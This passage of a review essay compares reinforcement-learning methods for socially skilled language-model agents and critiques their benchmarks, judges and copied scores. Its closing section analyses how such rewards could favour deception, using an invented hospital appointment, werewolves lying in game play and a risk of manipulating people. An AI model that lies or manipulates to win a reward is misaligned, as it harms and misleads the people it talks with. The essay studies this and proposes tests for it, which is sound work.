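In one published example, the judge gives opposite scores to two similar conversations. Ethan wants Benjamin to take faster turns in a board game, without offending him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit and Ethan agrees, which the judge scores as a failure. When the trained model plays Ethan, Benjamin suggests calling a timer if he stalls again, Ethan proposes setting one for the next turn, and they settle on ninety seconds, which the judge scores as a success. Benjamin raised the idea and the game got its time limit in both conversations,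 though Wang and colleagues explain the different scores by saying that only the trained model took the initiative.

### AgentSense and the information nobody states

*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the training carries over to different material. Its 1,225 scenarios come from 245 templates extracted from film and television scripts, each filled with five sets of invented characters. The templates replace names and places that could let models recognise the scripts. A scenario can have more than two characters, each with several goals, and they speak in random order for up to about 15 turns. In the original evaluation, the agent, the other characters and outside judge models each assess whether the agent reached its goals.

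Averaged over the four partners, SocialRL raised goal achievement on AgentSense from 58.4 to 66.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 73.3 to 80.5 for Qwen3-8B and from 46.3 to 68.1 for Gemma, but only from 86.0 to 87.2 for Llama. The training scenarios came from SOTOPIA-π, so what the agents learned evidently applies to other kinds of scenario too. Relationship scores also improved, but the text of the paper overstates the gain for Qwen3-8B. It reports 0.293, which comes from subtracting the untrained model's score on SOTOPIA-π instead of its score on AgentSense, 0.392. The correct gain is 0.052.

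Wang and colleagues present AgentSense as a test of inferring unstated information. The benchmark has a separate test for this, with 363 scenarios in which some characters hold private information and the others answer multiple-choice questions about it afterwards. GPT-4o answered 76.9 percent correctly in the original study, but in a sample of 100 questions it got 62 percent right before any conversation took place. The SocialRL results cover goals and relationships but not these questions, so they don't show that the agents became better at working out what others were hiding.

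### Agreeable scores and lost goals

The human audit that gave the judge's correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 for whole dialogues also covered 497 individual turns from 100 dialogues. The reward model's scores for these turns correlated at 0.816 with the average rating of three annotators. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may reflect differences in quality between whole conversations. Training depends more on distinguishing between different remarks at the same point in a conversation, which the audit didn't test.

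Wang and colleagues report that the agents still compromise too much, respond rigidly when a partner does something unexpected, and lose track of earlier details in very long dialogues.

The process scores may encourage the first of these. With the fixed early-stage weights, a gracious surrender that fails every goal and strategy criterion but passes all the others scores 0.80, while a firm remark that fails only on relational attunement scores 0.70. The outcome reward should correct this, but only if the agent succeeds often enough to learn that holding firm works.

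On SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-5.5 as partner, two of the four agents had lower goal scores after training. Qwen3-8B fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma from 7.05 to 6.22, while their relationship scores rose from −0.07 to 0.26 and from −0.12 to 0.39, as one would expect if the agents conceded too readily. Wang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of goal achievement below which the agent may not compromise. Rather than these declines, the paper emphasises that the trained Qwen3-8B beat behaviour cloning by 0.83 points, but the cloned model was Qwen2.5-7B, which started from a much lower score.

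## How far the results can be compared and trusted

Each of these methods beat the earlier ones in its own paper, but the papers used different judges, partners and starting models. A higher score in one paper therefore doesn't show that its method is better.

| System | Unit of credit | Who assigns it, and when | Qualities rewarded | Algorithm | Judge in tests | Partner in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
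| SOTOPIA-π | Whole conversation | GPT-4, at the end | Goal | Imitation of the best conversations | GPT-4, people | GPT-3.5 |
| GELI | Utterance | Reward model fitted to final ratings and listeners' faces | Positive feeling | PPO | Crowd workers | None (single replies) |
| SDPO | Segment, mostly three turns | GPT-4o, at the end, with five replays | Goal, then relationship | Variant of DPO | GPT-4o | Itself, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
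| Sotopia-RL | Utterance | GPT-4o, at the end | Goal, relationship, knowledge | GRPO | GPT-4o and four others | Imitation model, GPT-4o and three others |
| SAVOIR | Utterance | Simulated continuations, after the end | Goal, relationship, knowledge | GRPO | GPT-4o | Itself, GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini |
| LHRL-VGR | Strategy and utterance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after each remark | Goal progress or following the strategy | GRPO | GPT-4o | Mainly GPT-4o |
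| OMAR | Turn, then token | Learned forecast, from one final score by GPT-5 | All seven SOTOPIA dimensions | PPO | GPT-5-Chat | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B |
| SocialRL | Turn | Qwen3.5-35B after each turn, plus a learned forecast | Six qualities and the goal | PPO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four models, up to GPT-5.5 |

Even when papers use the same judge and partner, their agents start from different levels of performance. SDPO, Sotopia-RL and LHRL-VGR all first train their agents by imitation, and all three papers report goal scores on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner.

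| System | After imitation | After full training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 5.71 | 6.69 | 0.98 |
| Sotopia-RL | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| LHRL-VGR | 7.11 | 7.65 | 0.54 |

LHRL-VGR has the highest final score but the smallest gain. It used the same base model as Sotopia-RL and was also trained to imitate GPT-4o, but its examples included the reasoning and strategy behind each remark. That difference in the imitation data may matter more than either method's changes to the reinforcement learning.

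### One agent in four papers

Sotopia-RL appears in more of these comparisons than any other trained agent, so its scores show how much a result can vary. With GPT-4o as partner and judge, Yu and colleagues report a goal score of 7.17 on the hard scenarios in their main comparison and 7.39 in their appendix. *SAVOIR* reports 6.68 for a rerun of Sotopia-RL.

If goal scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5, an average over 140 conversations has a standard error of about 0.21, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.30. The gap between 7.17 and 7.39 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 7.39 and 6.68 is more than twice the standard error, so something besides chance probably contributed, such as a new training run or different hardware settings.

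This matters for the ranking because SAVOIR's score of 7.18 is 0.50 above the rerun, equal to the original main result and below the one in the appendix. SAVOIR's average across all seven dimensions is 3.51, which is below both of the original figures, 3.61 and 3.69.

*SAVOIR* states in a footnote that its Sotopia-RL results come from a reproduction with the official code. But three of the four pairs of scores are identical to pairs Yu and colleagues had already published.

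| Test in *SAVOIR* | Goal and average given for Sotopia-RL | Where the same pair appears in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, all scenarios | 7.80 and 3.55 | Imitation alone, with the imitation model as partner |
| Self-play, hard scenarios | 7.81 and 3.80 | Sotopia-RL, with the imitation model as partner |
| GPT-4o as partner, all scenarios | 8.31 and 3.90 | Sotopia-RL, with GPT-4o as partner |
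| GPT-4o as partner, hard scenarios | 6.68 and 3.29 | Nowhere |

A real rerun would be unlikely to match six numbers to two decimal places. Feng and colleagues most likely reran only the last test and copied the other figures, taking one pair from the wrong row. A possible sign of the mistake is that, in the self-play results in their table, Sotopia-RL appears to score the same on the hard scenarios as on the full set, while every other system scores clearly lower on the hard scenarios.

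The wrong row affects Feng and colleagues' claim that SAVOIR improves on Sotopia-RL by 1.3 to 8.1 percent. The 8.1 percent comes from comparing SAVOIR's 8.43 with 7.80, the score for imitation alone. Yu and colleagues' actual figure for Sotopia-RL on the full set was 8.57, which is higher than SAVOIR's. Comparing 8.43 with 8.57 would also be unsound, because Sotopia-RL was talking to the imitation model and SAVOIR was talking to itself.

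Copying published scores is common and saves a lot of computation, but it can make a result look better confirmed than it is. With GPT-4o as partner, Yu and colleagues, *SAVOIR* and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* report identical scores for seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the trained agents EPO and DSI. The three papers almost certainly share one set of measurements. If GPT-4o scored low by chance in those tests, every later paper that reuses its score will overstate how well new agents perform relative to GPT-4o.

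These shared scores also limit Yu and colleagues' claim that Sotopia-RL is state of the art on both sets of scenarios. On the full set, it scores 8.31, slightly below EPO's 8.41 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.42 in the same table.

### A different partner, a different winner

Wang and colleagues retrained Sotopia-RL, SDPO and an imitation model for their SocialRL comparison. On the SOTOPIA-π scenarios, averaged over four partners, Sotopia-RL reached its goal only 1.2 percentage points more often than the imitation model. The imitation model improved the relationship more, by an average of 0.292 against 0.260. Across AgentSense and both sets of SOTOPIA scenarios, Sotopia-RL did slightly better on both measures.

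The averages hide large differences between partners. The next table shows goal scores on the hard scenarios. The first four agents are versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Partner | Untrained | Imitation | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL | GPT-5.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 5.17 | 6.92 | 6.34 | 8.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 3.94 | 4.68 | 6.06 | 8.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.43 | 6.03 | 7.75 |
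| GPT-5.5 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.34 | 5.54 | 6.95 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as partner, Sotopia-RL scored 1.54 points higher than the untrained model and beat SocialRL. With the two strongest partners, it did about as well as the untrained model, and with GPT-5.5 it scored 0.77 points below the model trained by imitation. Wang and colleagues ran each pairing five times, and the two scores behind the 0.77-point gap had standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.37 across runs. Evaluation noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but repeated tests of one trained model don't measure how much the results would change if it were trained again.

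If Qwen2.5-7B had been the only partner tested, Sotopia-RL would have ranked above SocialRL. Qwen2.5-7B is the Sotopia-RL agent before training, so the agent may have learned what persuades models like itself. Yu and colleagues' original tests are partly consistent with this, since their agent gained far more with GPT-4o as partner than with Claude.

However, the rerun isn't a clean replication, because Wang and colleagues retrained the agent for a comparison with their own method and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4o as judge. Some of these results could also have arisen because the retrained agent was weaker than the original Sotopia-RL agent. Testing the original agent with GPT-5.5 as its partner, and scoring it with both judges, would separate the two explanations.

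A stronger partner can make the task easier or harder. On the SOTOPIA-π scenarios, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal in 33.5 percent of conversations with another Qwen2.5-7B and in 52.5 percent with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 57.0 to 78.9 percent with the same change of partner, but on the hard scenarios its score fell from 8.49 to 6.95.

One plausible reason is that a capable partner understands a reasonable proposal and clearly accepts it when the goals are compatible, but defends its own interests when the goals conflict. The scoring may add to the effect, because the judge on SOTOPIA-π needs a quotation in which the partner agrees or makes a firm commitment, and a weak partner may stay friendly throughout the conversation without ever giving one.

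### Do reasoning models lack social skill?

*SAVOIR* concludes that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning, and suggests that long deliberation may even hinder it. The evidence is a table of results on the hard scenarios, which compares five models from 2024 and 2025 with three that answer without a long reasoning phase.

| Model | Reasons at length first | Self-play | With GPT-4o |
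|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 6.34 | 6.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 6.33 | 6.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 5.67 | 6.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | yes | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | yes | 5.14 | 6.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 5.86 | 6.20 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 5.35 | 6.19 |

With GPT-4o as partner, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 did as well as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude. The reasoning models fell clearly behind mainly in self-play, where a low score is ambiguous because two tough negotiators with conflicting goals may leave each other with little. Consistent with this, o1 scored almost a point higher with GPT-4o than with itself. But Feng and colleagues illustrate their claim with a self-play result, the 54.3 percent gap between SAVOIR and o3-mini.

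The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is more informative because both models were trained from the same base model. R1 scored about 0.5 lower in both columns. This is some evidence that R1's reasoning training didn't help in these conversations, but it comes from only one pair of models and one judge.

Results for small models trained in SOTOPIA suggest the opposite. Before training, instructing Qwen2.5-7B to reason first did not help. It scored 5.90 on the hard scenarios without such instructions, 5.54 with a standard reasoning prompt and 5.91 with LHRL-VGR's format. But after training, agents that reason before they speak had the two highest scores with GPT-4o as partner, 7.65 for LHRL-VGR and 7.50 for AMPO. Yu and colleagues consider it unfair to compare AMPO with Sotopia-RL because AMPO generates more than 640 tokens per utterance on average. This is a fair objection about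 computation, but AMPO's score also shows that deliberation can go together with social success.

The much newer GPT-5.5 also outperforms the trained small models. Wang and colleagues used it as a reference without training it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged all the conversations, so GPT-5.5 did not grade its own. The table compares GPT-5.5's average scores over the four partners with those of the SocialRL agent that had the highest goal score on each benchmark.

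| Benchmark | Best SocialRL agent | Its goal result | GPT-5.5 | Its relationship change | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | Llama 3.1-8B | 59.6% | 69.0% | 0.341 | 0.388 |
| AgentSense | Llama 3.1-8B | 87.2% | 91.7% | 0.524 | 0.490 |
| SOTOPIA-all | Llama 3.1-8B | 8.00 | 8.66 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| SOTOPIA-hard | Qwen3-8B | 7.07 | 7.99 | 0.72 | 2.18 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest goal scores in every setting, and on the hard scenarios it also improves the relationship much more than the trained Qwen3-8B does. SocialRL contributed little to the small model's better relationship score on AgentSense, since the untrained Llama model already scored 0.518.

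SAVOIR's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model can match proprietary ones was true of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but, judging by the SocialRL tests, doesn't hold for GPT-5.5. Those tests didn't include SAVOIR or LHRL-VGR, so a direct comparison might show a smaller gap. The results also don't show whether reasoning helps, because that would require testing the same model with its reasoning on and off.

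GPT-5.5's lead over the Llama models shrinks when the partner is also GPT-5.5. With that partner in the hard scenarios, GPT-5.5 scored 6.95, the trained Llama model 6.77 and the untrained Llama model 6.71. Neither a better model nor SocialRL's training raised the score much, perhaps because neither side can get everything it wants when their goals conflict.

### Nobody has haggled with a person

In the experiments behind the first table, no trained agent held a conversation with a human partner. People only read and rated transcripts or single replies, and even then they scored SOTOPIA-π's and Sotopia-RL's agents lower than the automatic judges did. A reader's rating of Ana's offer also doesn't show whether a tired flatmate would accept it.

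The original SOTOPIA study is the closest available evidence on conversations with people, because people took part in it as characters. GPT-4 did worse than its human partners on the hard tasks. The judge's believability ratings also agreed less with human ratings when people played the characters. A judge checked only on conversations between models may therefore be less accurate on conversations with people.

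Training against models could produce habits that people dislike. For example, Sotopia-RL's agent produces utterances more than four times as long as people's in the original study. A language model processes every word and usually answers each point politely, whereas a person may skim, lose patience or react to the one sentence that sounds false. SocialRL's rerun of Sotopia-RL lost nearly all of its advantage when only the partner model changed, which makes this more worrying.

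Choosing a stronger model as partner wouldn't solve the problem. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, success was more likely in ordinary scenarios and less likely in hard ones, and there is no evidence of which model, if any, a given person resembles. Skills learned in simulation can carry over. The model from the earlier Werewolf project, for example, won most of its games against expert players. But a partner's moods matter less in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner than in a conversation between flatmates.

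A direct test would be feasible. Volunteers could play the flatmate, with a private goal of their own, and talk to either the imitation model or the trained agent without knowing which. If goal scores again have a standard deviation of 2.5, about 45 conversations per agent would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 1.48, which Yu and colleagues measured with GPT-4o. Detecting a gain of 0.5, the size of SAVOIR's lead over the rerun, would take almost 400 conversations per agent. The volunteers could also report whether they felt pressured and whether they intended to keep the agreement, which can't be determined from a transcript.

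### Honesty has no score of its own

An agent can also reach its goal by lying, and none of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions directly measures honesty. The secrets score rewards some concealment, because it falls when a character reveals a hidden intention. The social rules score can fall if the judge considers a lie immoral, but the penalty may be too small to matter.

Suppose Ana wants to sleep in on Saturday. If she says so, her flatmate agrees only to a partial swap and she scores 6 for her goal. If she invents a hospital appointment, he takes the whole shift and she scores 9. If the judge deducts 2 points for social rules and everything else stays equal, the lie still raises the average of the seven dimensions by 1/7, or about 0.14. OMAR trains on a combination of all seven, so its reward could be higher for the lie.

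The standard version of Sotopia-RL doesn't reward following social rules. GPT-4o would probably rate the invented appointment as the most important remark, and multiplying that rating by the goal score would give it the highest label in the conversation. Yu and colleagues mention misleading claims that secure a better deal as an example of why credit is hard to assign, not as behaviour that training might reinforce.

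SocialRL's judge would not necessarily detect the lie either. It is given Ana's name, her goal and the dialogue, and it decides whether she reached her goal by checking for a clear commitment from her flatmate. It must score the change in the relationship only from the flatmate's point of view. He believes her, so he may like her more for trusting him with a health problem. The reward model that scores each turn generates its own criteria and could include honesty among them, but its instructions don't require it to.

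*SAVOIR* presents one case as evidence that its reward model rewards honesty. Noah is selling a dresser with a missing handle and wants more than $172.50 for the set. He admits the defect, adds that he still has the handle, and says the set is worth the money. The reward model scores this highly, whereas Feng and colleagues say other models often treat the mention of a defect as negative. But the buyer had just said he knew about the handle from the listing, so Noah had nothing to gain by hiding it. The example shows that the model rewards a tactful admission, but not that it would reward honesty that hurt the speaker's interests.

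The clearest examples of deception come from OMAR's Werewolf games, where the rules call for it. In one game, a werewolf claims to be the Seer, a villager who can discover other players' roles, and urges everyone to work together against the remaining werewolves. *One Model, All Roles* reports that surviving werewolves had concealed their identity far more often than those voted out. A reward for winning can favour such behaviour. The experiments don't address whether deception spreads to negotiations, where the model is supposed to be honest.

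LHRL-VGR acknowledges that socially skilled agents could manipulate people. It recommends safeguards against deception and says that its training rewarded success at tasks rather than influence over others. This distinction is hard to maintain in SOTOPIA, because many of the tasks are to influence someone. For instance, Mia's goal on the camping trip is to persuade William to share his blanket.

Deception would be easier to measure in SOTOPIA than in most real conversations, because the characters' instructions can specify what is true. Researchers could delete the mention of the missing handle from Noah's listing, keep it in his private profile and have the buyer ask about the dresser's condition. They could then count how often the agent conceals or denies the defect before training, after training with a reward for the sale price, and after training with the same reward minus a penalty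 for each false statement. A second version in which the defect doesn't affect the price would show whether the agent lies only when lying could raise the price.
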